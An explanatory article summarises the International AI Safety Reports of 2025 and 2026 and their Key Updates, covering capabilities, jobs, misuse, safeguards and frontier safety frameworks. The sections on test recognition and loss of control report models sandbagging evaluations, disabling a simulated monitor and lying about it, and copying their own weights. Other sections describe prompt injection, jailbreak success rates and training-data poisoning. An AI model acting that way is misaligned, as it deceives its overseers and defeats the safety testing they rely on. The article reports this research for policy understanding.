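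Early data showed that AI had raised some workers' productivity and reduced demand for others. Customer service agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive on average. Four months after its release, ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs advertised on one online marketplace by 2% and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. Among American firms that used AI, 27% had used it to replace some workers' tasks. But only 5% reported a change in their number of employees, and more than half of those firms had added employees.

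Some economists thought that widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no sudden change. Much of the disagreement was over how fast AI would improve and how fast businesses would adopt it. Earlier technologies had taken decades to spread through the economy, and one study estimated that only 23% of the visual tasks that computers could take over were worth automating at current costs. But people were adopting generative AI faster than they had adopted the personal computer or the internet. In one survey, more than 24% of American workers used it every week.

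The effect on inequality was also uncertain. In the United States, the jobs most exposed to language models paid about $90,000 a year, so high earners might gain the most, or lose the most if AI replaced them. Within an occupation, however, the least experienced workers often benefited most. The report expressed more confidence that automation would shift income from workers to owners of capital, and that losing a job does lasting damage. Displaced workers who find new jobs can earn 5% to 30% less for as long as 20 years.

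### The other nine risks

The remaining risks got chapters of their own, although the 2026 Report later dropped several of them.

| Class | Risk | Finding | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals | Criminals used AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images | How often this happened |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | AI-written messages could persuade people in experiments | Effects outside experiments; only 8 of 99 studies of fake news tried to measure direct impact |
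| Malfunctions | Unreliability | Systems invented facts and wrote faulty code | How well the available remedies worked |
| Malfunctions | Bias | Models treated some groups unfairly, and responded differently to African American English | How to measure bias, and when it was low enough |
| Systemic | Global research divide | US developers made 56% of notable models in 2023 | Whether training and infrastructure in poorer countries would help |
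| Systemic | Market concentration | Three companies had 67% of the cloud computing market | How a fault in one popular model would spread |
| Systemic | Environment | AI caused roughly 0.1% to 0.28% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions | Future growth, since companies published little data |
| Systemic | Privacy | Models could leak personal data, but researchers had not found widespread violations | How many leaks stayed hidden |
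| Systemic | Copyright | Websites were increasingly blocking AI developers from copying their content | How courts would apply the law to training |

A separate chapter dealt with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Outside researchers can study these models closely, and people who can't afford to train a model can adapt one to their own language or profession. But malicious users can remove the safeguards. Developers also cannot recall the copies, and even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, fit on a USB stick.

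The experts broadly agreed that an open release should be judged by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what people can already do with closed models or other technology. This keeps critics from blaming a model for information that is in any library. The experts also pointed out a weakness in this approach: if each release adds only a little risk to the one before, a series of acceptable increases could add up to an unacceptable risk. They therefore thought that companies or regulators needed to set a fixed limit in advance.

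### The evidence dilemma

For many of the gravest risks, there was some evidence but not enough to settle the matter. The International AI Safety Report called the problem this creates for governments the "evidence dilemma". Measures adopted early may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for proof, the harm may arrive before they are ready or become impossible to prevent.

The dilemma is worst when risks appear suddenly. One example in the report is students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year as general-purpose AI became available. A school that waited for good data on AI cheating would have got it only after its students had changed how they did their homework.

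AI can also gain abilities suddenly. For example, language models above a certain size could add large numbers accurately when asked to work step by step, although nobody had programmed them to. Researchers disagreed about how sudden such changes were, and some had begun to predict them. If they succeed, governments will get more warning, which will make the dilemma less severe.

Cheating illustrates how quickly a problem can emerge but not how severe it can be, because schools could respond afterwards by changing their exams. There is no similar remedy after the release of an open-weight model that turns out to help with biological weapons, so the case for acting early is much stronger there. A government also needs less evidence to require a company to report its test results than to stop it from releasing a model, because reporting is far less burdensome.

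The January 2025 International AI Safety Report described two approaches that might help. Under the first, companies or governments agree in advance on warning signs and on what they will do if these appear. Under the second, a developer has to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The choice determines who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Under the first approach, development continues until a test detects a problem, while under the second, the developer can't release the model until it has made its case. In keeping with its mandate, the report recommended neither.

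### Why the safeguards were incomplete

The report was more definite about safeguards than about most of the risks. It found that several techniques helped, but that no method could reliably stop a model from producing even plainly unsafe outputs.

Developers can start by training a model to behave better. In "adversarial training", they show it inputs designed to make it misbehave and teach it to resist them. This works against the attacks the developers thought of, but outsiders kept finding new ones with low to moderate effort. Developers also have people rate a model's answers and train it to produce answers that get high ratings. On difficult questions, though, people may give a wrong answer a high rating because they missed the mistake, so the model can learn to make its errors harder to spot.

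Evaluators mostly tested models with "spot checks" in selected situations, which differ from the conditions of real use. Thorough testing needs time, expertise and direct access to the model and its training data, but companies typically gave outside evaluators less access than they needed. Researchers could not make up for these gaps by examining a model's internal workings, because their methods for explaining its outputs were still very limited.

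After releasing a system, companies can monitor its use and block harmful requests, but moderately skilled users could often get around these controls. Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content also had limits. In one experiment, warning labels raised the share of people who spotted a fake video only from 10.7% to 21.6%. For victims of sexual deepfakes, proof that an image is fake may not undo the damage.

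The report described combining safeguards as promising because each one was imperfect. It compared this to infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand washing each stop some infections. However, extra layers add cost and delay, and they help less if the same attack gets through all of them. Controls built into computer chips might one day help governments check that developers were following the rules, but no reliable version existed at the time.

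Some of these problems are technical. Engineers can estimate the risk of failure in other safety-critical industries, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all, and its developers have a limited understanding of how it works. Users of AI agents also may not know what the agents are doing. Other problems come from the people involved. Companies told outsiders little about their models, particularly before release, and competition gave both companies and governments reasons to spend less on safety.

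### The note on o3

Bengio added a two-page note about OpenAI's o3 to the front of the 2025 Report after the writing had ended. The note has a chart of o3's scores on some of the hardest tests in the field, including FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), AIME (a mathematics competition for elite students), SWE-bench (real software problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning).

Bengio did not give individual scores. o3 did significantly better than any previous model on several of the tests, and on some it outperformed many, but not all, human experts. The breakthrough that had surprised him was on the abstract reasoning test. However, these were only test results. OpenAI had not released o3, and there was no public information on how well it handled open-ended work in the real world.

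Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. Letting a model use more computing power on each problem seemed to overcome some earlier limitations, which weakened the argument that AI would stall if larger training runs stopped producing better models. The extra computing was expensive, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that showed how developers could reduce the cost. Bengio also wanted more research on whether developers' growing use of AI would speed up AI development.

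In the note, Bengio told readers of the report to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed the risks. He had seen no evidence that confirmed or ruled out a major new danger from o3. Footnotes in the chapters on capabilities, cyberattacks and biological weapons referred readers to the note. The chapters on jobs and loss of control had no such footnote at the start, although Bengio had said o3 was relevant to both. The omission was important for loss of control, because that chapter's forecast depended on how fast AI was improving.

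This was awkward for a report meant to appear about once a year. Its evidence was eight weeks old at publication and would be 14 months old when the next full edition came out. The best score on the PhD-level science test had risen by 21 percentage points in the four months between GPT-4o and o1-preview. Bengio could add a note about a new model in January, but he could not have 96 experts reassess 13 risks in the same few weeks, so readers had to work out for themselves how much o3 changed.

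## Why were two updates issued in late 2025, and what did they add?

Bengio's team introduced Key Updates because AI was changing too fast for an annual report to keep up. The January 2025 report had needed a last-minute note on o3, and by autumn much more of it was out of date. In January, reasoning models were new and nobody was sure how much they would matter. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October millions of people were using them every day. They also worried that people were getting used to the progress and now saw abilities that would have startled them a year earlier as minor product improvements, which made it hard to judge how fast AI was advancing.

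*First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 15 October 2025, stated that significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks. It covered new capabilities and some of the risks they affected. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published on 25 November, covered what developers and governments were doing about the risks.

Even a short report goes out of date quickly. The First Key Update put the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, at over 60%. By the day of publication, the best score had passed 70%, according to the official press release, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

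### Shorter reports by smaller teams

The updates are less than a tenth as long as a full edition. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the Chair, lists the 2026 Report at 220 pages.

| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 20 pages plus references | 17 pages plus references | 220 pages |
| Writers under the Chair | 18 | 13 | 33 |
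| Senior Advisers | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Individual reviewers thanked | 5 | 3 | About 70 |
| Companies listed as reviewers | None | None | 18 |
| Civil society groups listed as reviewers | None | None | 30 |

Eleven people, led by Clare and Prunkl, wrote for both updates. The updates covered only subjects with a lot of new evidence. They also left out the discussions of the main challenges for policymakers and the gaps in the evidence that Bengio and colleagues included in each section of the 2026 Report.

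Bengio kept ultimate responsibility for the text, and the Expert Advisory Panel again gave only technical feedback. DFKI, the German AI research centre that Antonio Krüger runs, says in *Second key update to the AI Safety Report* that he contributed to the second update as Germany's nominee. The panel's formal rights were less clear than for a full edition, because the UK government's principles contain no procedure for updates. A member who objected to a finding therefore had no explicit right to a printed dissent.

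It is also unclear whether companies saw the drafts. Neither update lists any that did, but in *First key update* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits four Australian contributors from civil society and industry, including the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence.

The lighter review probably sped up the updates, but it also meant that fewer people checked their evidence, which was very new. The writers put an asterisk next to any reference published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors from AI companies. In the First Key Update, every reference for the precautions companies took against biological misuse has an asterisk.

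### How training in reasoning raised performance

Developers had long used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to make chatbots follow instructions and converse naturally. The newer method rewards a model for solving problems correctly. For example, a developer might give it a maths problem with a known answer. The model writes out its steps, and a program checks the result. If the answer is right, training adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to work the same way again. Bengio and colleagues noted that this improves problem-solving without requiring larger new datasets.

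The method works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Developers combined it with more computing power for each answer.

In July 2025, several general-purpose models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, by solving five of its six problems. The table gives other results that Bengio and colleagues reported in the update or in their accompanying article.

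| Measure | Earlier result | Result by autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | About 75% in December 2024 | 85% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | About 10% in early 2025 | About 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in over 100 fields) | About 5% in early 2025 | About 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | About 40% in late 2024 | Over 60% |
| Length of software task completed half the time | About 40 minutes in January 2025 | Over 2 hours in August |

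The last row measures how long the task would take a person, not how long the AI system spends on it.

Most of these gains did not require bigger training runs, although the four models with the largest training runs yet also came out in 2025. Growth in training compute, one of the main tools for forecasting AI, became less reliable because two models with equally large training runs could now differ a lot in ability. The January 2025 report had relied heavily on this tool to estimate how far models might advance. Bengio and colleagues thought developers would probably find more such techniques, and that further improvement was more likely than a plateau.

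Some researchers doubted that the models were really reasoning. One study found that they failed above a certain level of complexity even with plenty of computing power, and another found that rephrasing the questions could lower scores by up to 65%. Models had also seen some of the tests before. Up to 35% of the text they produced on SWE-bench Verified matched the benchmark word for word, compared with 18% on similar coding tests. On a programming benchmark designed to prevent this, the best reasoning model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools.

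Performance also dropped in more realistic settings. The best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation and 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm. On open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded only 12% of the time.

In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers used AI every day, although 47% said they distrusted it somewhat or highly. In experiments at large companies, developers with AI assistance completed 26% more tasks. But in a study of 16 experienced developers working on large projects they knew well, they took 19% longer with AI. These results can both be right, since someone who already knows where the problem is may lose time explaining it to a model.

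Scientists used AI to review literature, design experiments and write laboratory protocols. At least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had stylistic signs of AI use, which is stronger evidence that AI helps with writing than that it helps with discovery. Evaluators found shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and some invented results in papers by an autonomous research system. Bengio and colleagues therefore described AI as a useful research assistant but not yet an independent scientist.

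AI's effect on jobs was still small overall. One study suggested that employment might be falling among young workers in occupations that used AI heavily, but several others found no clear effect on total employment or wages. The update also discussed AI companions, which are apps that users form continuing personal relationships with. The January 2025 report had no chapter on them. Some of these services reported tens of millions of active users. They might relieve loneliness, but researchers had also raised concerns about emotional dependence, and there were reported cases of self-harm.

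### Biological weapons and the companies' precautions

The January 2025 report had found that OpenAI's o1 could write better plans than experts, but that laboratory work remained an obstacle. The First Key Update added evidence that models could help with laboratory work too. In one study, language models troubleshot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested, using knowledge that virologists consider rare. AI systems could also design proteins that bound to human targets far more effectively than natural ones. Cloud laboratories, which let customers run automated experiments, could shorten some work from months to hours.

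Bengio and colleagues were cautious about what this meant for real attacks. Many of the studies had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated, and models helped more with some stages of making a weapon than with others. Bengio and colleagues described no laboratory trial with novices, and the lack of one had been the biggest gap in January. Experts still disagreed about whether current models would substantially help realistic attackers.

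Three companies added safeguards to new models as a precaution. Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which combine stronger security against theft of the model with restrictions meant to prevent its use for weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was capable enough to require these measures, but could not rule it out. OpenAI applied similar safeguards to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent because it could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to count as an early warning sign, and it also added protections.

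This was a partial response to the evidence dilemma, since the companies accepted some burden before anyone had proved a danger. But they also ran the tests, interpreted the results and chose the safeguards themselves. Their decisions are good evidence that they could no longer show their models to be harmless, but much weaker evidence that the models were dangerous. Users could also get around many of the safeguards in use at the time, for example by claiming to need the information for legitimate research.

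### Cyberattacks

AI had become better at finding and fixing software flaws. In the final of a competition run by the US agency DARPA, the teams' systems together found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. But the First Key Update credited a single system with both results. In another study, the best models' success rate at writing a working attack on a known flaw in one attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their article that GPT-4.1 had discovered seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 had discovered 22.

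Evidence from outside the laboratory also increased. AI companies reported that criminals and groups linked to governments were using their models to study published security flaws, write code for hacking tools and avoid detection. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported a rise in language models made for crime, which reduce the skill an attacker needs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered it almost certain that AI would make attacks more effective by 2027.

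AI systems still struggled to complete an attack without human guidance, so Bengio and colleagues saw people working with AI as the main near-term threat. As in January, they did not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. An attacker may need only one serious flaw, while a defender has to fix them all, but the attacker usually has to complete several steps and can be caught at each of them. Defenders were also under growing time pressure, and in some cases had only days to install a patch after a flaw became public.

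### Models that recognize tests

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves the same way during the test as it does afterwards. The First Key Update described studies in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour.

A model that can recognize tests can mislead a developer in two ways. It might behave well during a test and differently with real users. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so that the developer underestimates it and releases it with too few safeguards. Running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem if the model can recognize those too.

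The evidence came from a few studies, mostly done under artificial conditions, and other research suggested that models were not yet good enough at such behaviour to cause harm in real use. The official press release from PR Newswire described models less cautiously, as "increasingly likely" to show awareness of being evaluated, while the update referred only to some systems in certain circumstances.

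Later evidence has supported the stronger wording. In early December 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer models increasingly detected safety tests and adapted their answers, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page.

Developers can look for signs of this in a reasoning model's chain of thought, which might reveal that the model suspects it is being tested. But the written steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The Second Key Update also warns that if developers train a model using feedback on its chain of thought, it may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted result, so developers can lose their best means of detecting the problem.

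### Layers of safeguards

Developers increasingly combine several safeguards, a strategy known as "defence-in-depth". The Second Key Update divides the technical measures into three layers. Developers first remove harmful material from the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They then add filters to the product to check users' requests and the model's answers. After release, they use tools such as watermarks to trace AI-generated content and detect misuse. Bengio and colleagues left a fourth layer, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for the 2026 Report.

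If each of three layers stopped nine out of ten attacks, and getting past one layer made it no easier to get past the next, only one attack in a thousand would succeed. In practice, attackers can design an attack to break each layer in turn, and research has shown that this can work.

The best measurements concern "prompt injection", in which an attacker gives a model an input meant to bypass its safeguards, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read. One study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from the public. Developers reported that the success rate fell slightly across models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but skilled attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

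If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would correspond to about 7% per attempt. A safeguard that stops 93% of attacks offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying.

Researchers found that attackers could make a model misbehave in response to a particular prompt by planting as few as 250 malicious documents in its training data, and that attacking larger models did not take many more. Models that researchers further trained to write insecure computer code unexpectedly gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Bengio and colleagues saw some evidence that getting around safeguards was becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

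Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data seemed to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones like offensive text. But the datasets are too large for developers to check easily, and some dangerous skills are also valuable. A model trained without information about software flaws would be less useful to hackers, but also to programmers trying to fix those flaws.

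Watermarks had improved too. Developers could watermark text by slightly favoring certain words, and images by adding pixel patterns that people do not notice. Fairly simple editing could still remove or forge these marks. Some developers had also started to require users to approve an agent's plan before the agent acted on it, which gives users more control but makes agents less convenient.

### Open-weight models

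Most of these layers disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, so protection depends largely on what the developer did during training. By November 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the gap had narrowed.

Researchers were trying to build protection into model weights with "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model or make it hard to restore. In several studies, training the model on fewer than 100 examples reversed this. Protection from filtering the original training data seemed to last longer, probably because the model never acquires the knowledge. Overall, Bengio and colleagues called the safeguards for open-weight models immature.

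Modified open-weight image models had already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But open-weight models also benefit the field, since developers of closed models often adopt techniques first tried on open ones. A year after the update, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as one of the gaps in the control of AI.

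### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's written plan for managing risks as its models become more capable. Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously. The company defines a level of dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and says what it will do if a model reaches that level, such as protecting the weights better, restricting access, or pausing development or release. Anthropic's protections for Claude 4 Opus came from such a framework.

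The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. This count includes frameworks that companies had announced but not necessarily published. The list includes companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

Bengio and colleagues could not establish whether the frameworks reduced risk. The press release, PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), states that "effectiveness is unknown". One reason was that most of the frameworks were less than a year old. Companies also had no agreed method for deciding how much risk was acceptable, and many frameworks did not connect a model's abilities to the real-world harm they could cause. Without that connection, an outsider cannot tell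 whether a company has set its limit too high.

Many of the promised measures were also voluntary, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them inconsistently. Companies did best on measures like watermarking and worst on securing model weights, even though anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's controls.

Outsiders had little information for checking how well companies managed risk. The OECD found that few of the 20 organizations reporting on their risk management under a G7 scheme disclosed their full methods or systematically tested whether their controls worked in practice. Other researchers found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documents. Some developers had begun to use "safety cases", which are structured arguments with evidence that a system will stay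 within acceptable limits. Engineers use these for aircraft and nuclear plants, but experts disagreed about whether they suit general-purpose AI.

The frameworks also depend on the tests that the First Key Update had called into question. If a model hides a dangerous ability during an evaluation, the company will not know that the model has reached the limit, and the framework will not trigger extra protection even if the company follows it perfectly.

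Governments had started to write their own rules and guidance, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Most dated from 2025, and Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge them. Independent verification of safety claims remained a weak point, and in November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also counted it among the remaining gaps.

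### No third update

No Key Update appears to have followed the 2026 Report. Searches of research papers, news and the wider web up to 6 December 2026 found only the two from 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised in June 2026, also refers to two, though this wording may date from the original version.

The first update came out eight and a half months after the January 2025 report. By early December 2026, ten months had passed since the 2026 Report without an update. Bengio had described the updates, in a PR Newswire release, as a way to keep decision-makers informed before the 2026 edition, so the team had not broken a promise. But AI had not slowed down, and an official who relied on the series in December 2026 was reading evidence at least ten months old.

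## What did the 2026 edition find, and what did it leave out?

Bengio's team published the 2026 Report on 3 February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025. It covers eight risks, compared with 13 in the 2025 Report. In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues describe "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing those risks had improved but were still insufficient. The contributors still disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and how severe the risks might become.

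### Strong test results and basic mistakes

At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. More than half of working-age adults in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore used them, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

Bengio and colleagues call AI's abilities "jagged". Systems that won gold medals in mathematics miscounted the objects in a picture, and a single pop-up advertisement could derail an agent working on a website. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia.

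The First Key Update measured agents by the length of the software tasks they could complete half the time. The 2026 Report puts more weight on the length they could complete 80% of the time, which rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour within a year. Agents that completed half of the tasks lasting two and a half hours completed fewer than a quarter of those lasting four hours. The tasks also left out common difficulties of real projects, such as incomplete information, so the results may overstate the agents' abilities.

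Researchers found that language models they had trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The models' scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a regulator who saw only those scores would have had no reason to worry. This is one case of what the report calls the "evaluation gap", the difference between how a system performs in tests and in use.

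Advanced abilities were also becoming easier to copy. In "distillation", a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers needed only 1,000 examples to produce a highly capable model this way. Distillation can't advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it helps poorer developers catch up. It works even when the stronger model's owner keeps the weights secret.

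### Four scenarios for 2030

The 2025 Report described future progress as possibly slow, rapid or extremely rapid. For the 2026 edition, the OECD developed four scenarios that were more detailed.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What would lead to it | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of help | Current methods reach their limits, or investment drops | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
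| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can run errands on a computer but cannot robustly learn new skills | Reasoning methods work less well outside subjects like mathematics, and bottlenecks slow growth | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many professional tasks that take people a month | Computing power, data and algorithms keep improving | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
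| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work, but mostly not at physical work | Major breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the work of improving AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible and gave no probabilities, so the range is about as wide as it was in 2025. The scenarios are still more useful than the three speeds of progress because each describes specific abilities. An official can check in 2027 or 2028 whether AI systems can do month-long projects, while "rapid" progress is too vague to check.

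The report includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters. In a pilot study, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Skilled general forecasters put the chance at 8%, but raised it to 18% if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Experts also saw an even chance that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

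Bengio and colleagues also projected that, if existing trends continued, AI agents could complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. The length of task that agents can complete would grow from half an hour to about 58 hours in four years if it doubled every seven months. The writers warned that the projection assumed a success rate of 80%, which is too low for many professional uses.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives two different figures for how much the computing power used in the largest training runs could grow by 2030. The chapter's summary puts the growth at 125 times, while the main text puts it at roughly 3,000 times. Growth of five times a year would produce the first figure in three years and the second in five, but the report does not explain the difference.

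According to the 2026 edition, shortages of electricity or chips were unlikely to stop training runs from growing before 2030. Funding was less certain, because the largest runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone and the next generation could cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Investors might stop paying for larger runs if AI products did not earn enough.

### Crime and manipulation

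People had become bad at recognizing AI-generated content. In one study, participants mistook GPT-4o's text for a person's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speakers 80% of the time. Detection tools did not solve the problem, since they performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets. Detection would not help with some material, such as sexual images of children, which does harm even when everyone knows it is fake.

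Criminals had used cloned voices and faces to get company executives to transfer millions. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% reported that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. It was still unclear how often such harms occurred, because most of the evidence came from databases of reported incidents and many victims are too embarrassed or afraid to come forward.

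The 2025 Report had a chapter on the manipulation of public opinion. The 2026 edition covers attempts to influence anyone's beliefs or behaviour, including by chatbots that flatter their users. The largest experiment, with almost 77,000 participants, found that conversations with AI moved people's views on policy issues by 12 percentage points. In a smaller experiment, AI systems shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 points, compared with 9 for human persuaders. When a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, participants' belief in them fell by 16.5 points and was still lower two months later.

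Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. In one study, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.8 points, so a model trained with 100 times as much compute would gain less than 4. There was little sign of widespread manipulation outside experiments. Only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flagged as misleading was AI-generated. A propagandist still has to get people to read the message, which often costs more than writing it, and readers may hear the other side.

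### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The International AI Safety Report 2026 considered it very likely that AI had contributed to the rise in phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive data. It considered AI's role secondary in data theft and the development of new attacks. Security companies had recorded more of these attacks too, but better detection could explain some of the increase.

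In January 2025, no published system had carried out a real intrusion by itself. Ten months later, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. There were still no reports of a fully autonomous attack. Agents lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from simple errors, and their performance varied widely with task difficulty. One system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

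The 2026 edition also repeats the First Key Update's mistake of crediting a single system with the DARPA finalists' combined result. This time the claim is in the executive summary, where politicians are most likely to see it.

On biological weapons, the main new evidence was a test by Anthropic that compared people using AI models without safeguards to people with only the internet. The models gave substantial help, but with harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon, so the result is more a warning than a measurement of the danger. The earlier studies that had found little or no such help had few participants and used older models. The 2026 report called for larger studies to confirm Anthropic's result, and an industry group had paid for one but not yet reported the results.

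The report also raised concerns about specialized biological AI tools. Researchers had used one to design a substantially altered virus from scratch, the first time AI had designed an entire genome. The virus infects only bacteria. In one survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source.

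### Unreliable systems and loss of control

AI systems had generally become more reliable, and businesses were giving them more to do. In one study, however, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Agents working together can also pass errors to one another, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. There was little evidence of such failures in real use, partly because few companies had deployed groups of agents.

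Experts were as divided on loss of control as they had been in 2025, and the 2026 Report again concluded that existing systems were not capable of it. Under the 2025 Report, loss of control would require a system with the necessary abilities and a tendency to use them against people's wishes. The 2026 Report added a third condition, an environment that gives the system the opportunity. This depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access and what it has permission to do. For instance, an agent with access to cloud servers could try to copy itself, but a customer service chatbot could not.

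Most of the new evidence came from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. One copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. The situations were artificial, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Models that tried to copy themselves under more realistic conditions ran into obstacles such as cloud computing companies' identity checks.

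The experiments mainly support the First Key Update's warning that tests can mislead developers. They don't establish that a model would try to escape human control in ordinary use.

### Jobs and human autonomy

As in the First Key Update, the evidence showed no clear effect on total employment but signs of harm to early-career workers. In the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of younger workers had fallen since the release of ChatGPT, while employment of older workers had held steady or grown. British firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions.

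Demand had also shifted between occupations. Freelance writers and translators lost work, but demand for programmers of machine learning systems rose by 24%. Economists still disagreed about whether AI would eventually perform nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. If it does, the early studies offer little evidence about what will follow, because they examined much weaker systems.

The chapter on human autonomy is the only risk chapter that is entirely new. Autonomy here means roughly the ability to form your own goals and act on them. AI could weaken it by letting skills decay, by encouraging people to accept its answers without checking, or by making them emotionally dependent. Three months after a group of clinicians started using AI to look for tumours, their ability to find tumours without it had fallen by about 6%. In an experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct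 an AI system's mistakes if doing so took extra effort.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or about a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07%, or about half a million, showed signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania. It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused these problems, since people who are already unwell may use it more. Studies of whether companion apps relieve or deepen loneliness were also inconclusive.

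Of the eight risks, the risk to human autonomy probably has the weakest evidence. The 2026 edition acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of autonomy in human interactions with AI and that few studies have lasted long enough to detect permanent changes.

### What the new edition dropped

The 2025 International AI Safety Report had a chapter on each of the 13 risks it covered. Six of those chapters have no counterpart in the 2026 edition.

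| 2025 Report | 2026 Report | What remains of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Full section |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Full section, with a wider subject |
| Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Full section |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Full section |
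| Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Full section |
| Bias | None | Weaker performance in some languages and cultures, as a limit on capabilities |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Full section |
| Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | Full section |
| Global AI R&D divide | None | A chart of models by country, and remarks on cost and unequal adoption |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | None | A passage on single points of failure |
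| Risks to the environment | None | Electricity, as a limit on AI's growth |
| Risks to privacy | None | Scattered remarks |
| Risks of copyright infringement | None | A remark on why companies hide their training data |
| None | Risks to human autonomy | New section |

The team also moved open-weight models from the chapter on risks to the one on risk management, where it added a section on societal resilience.

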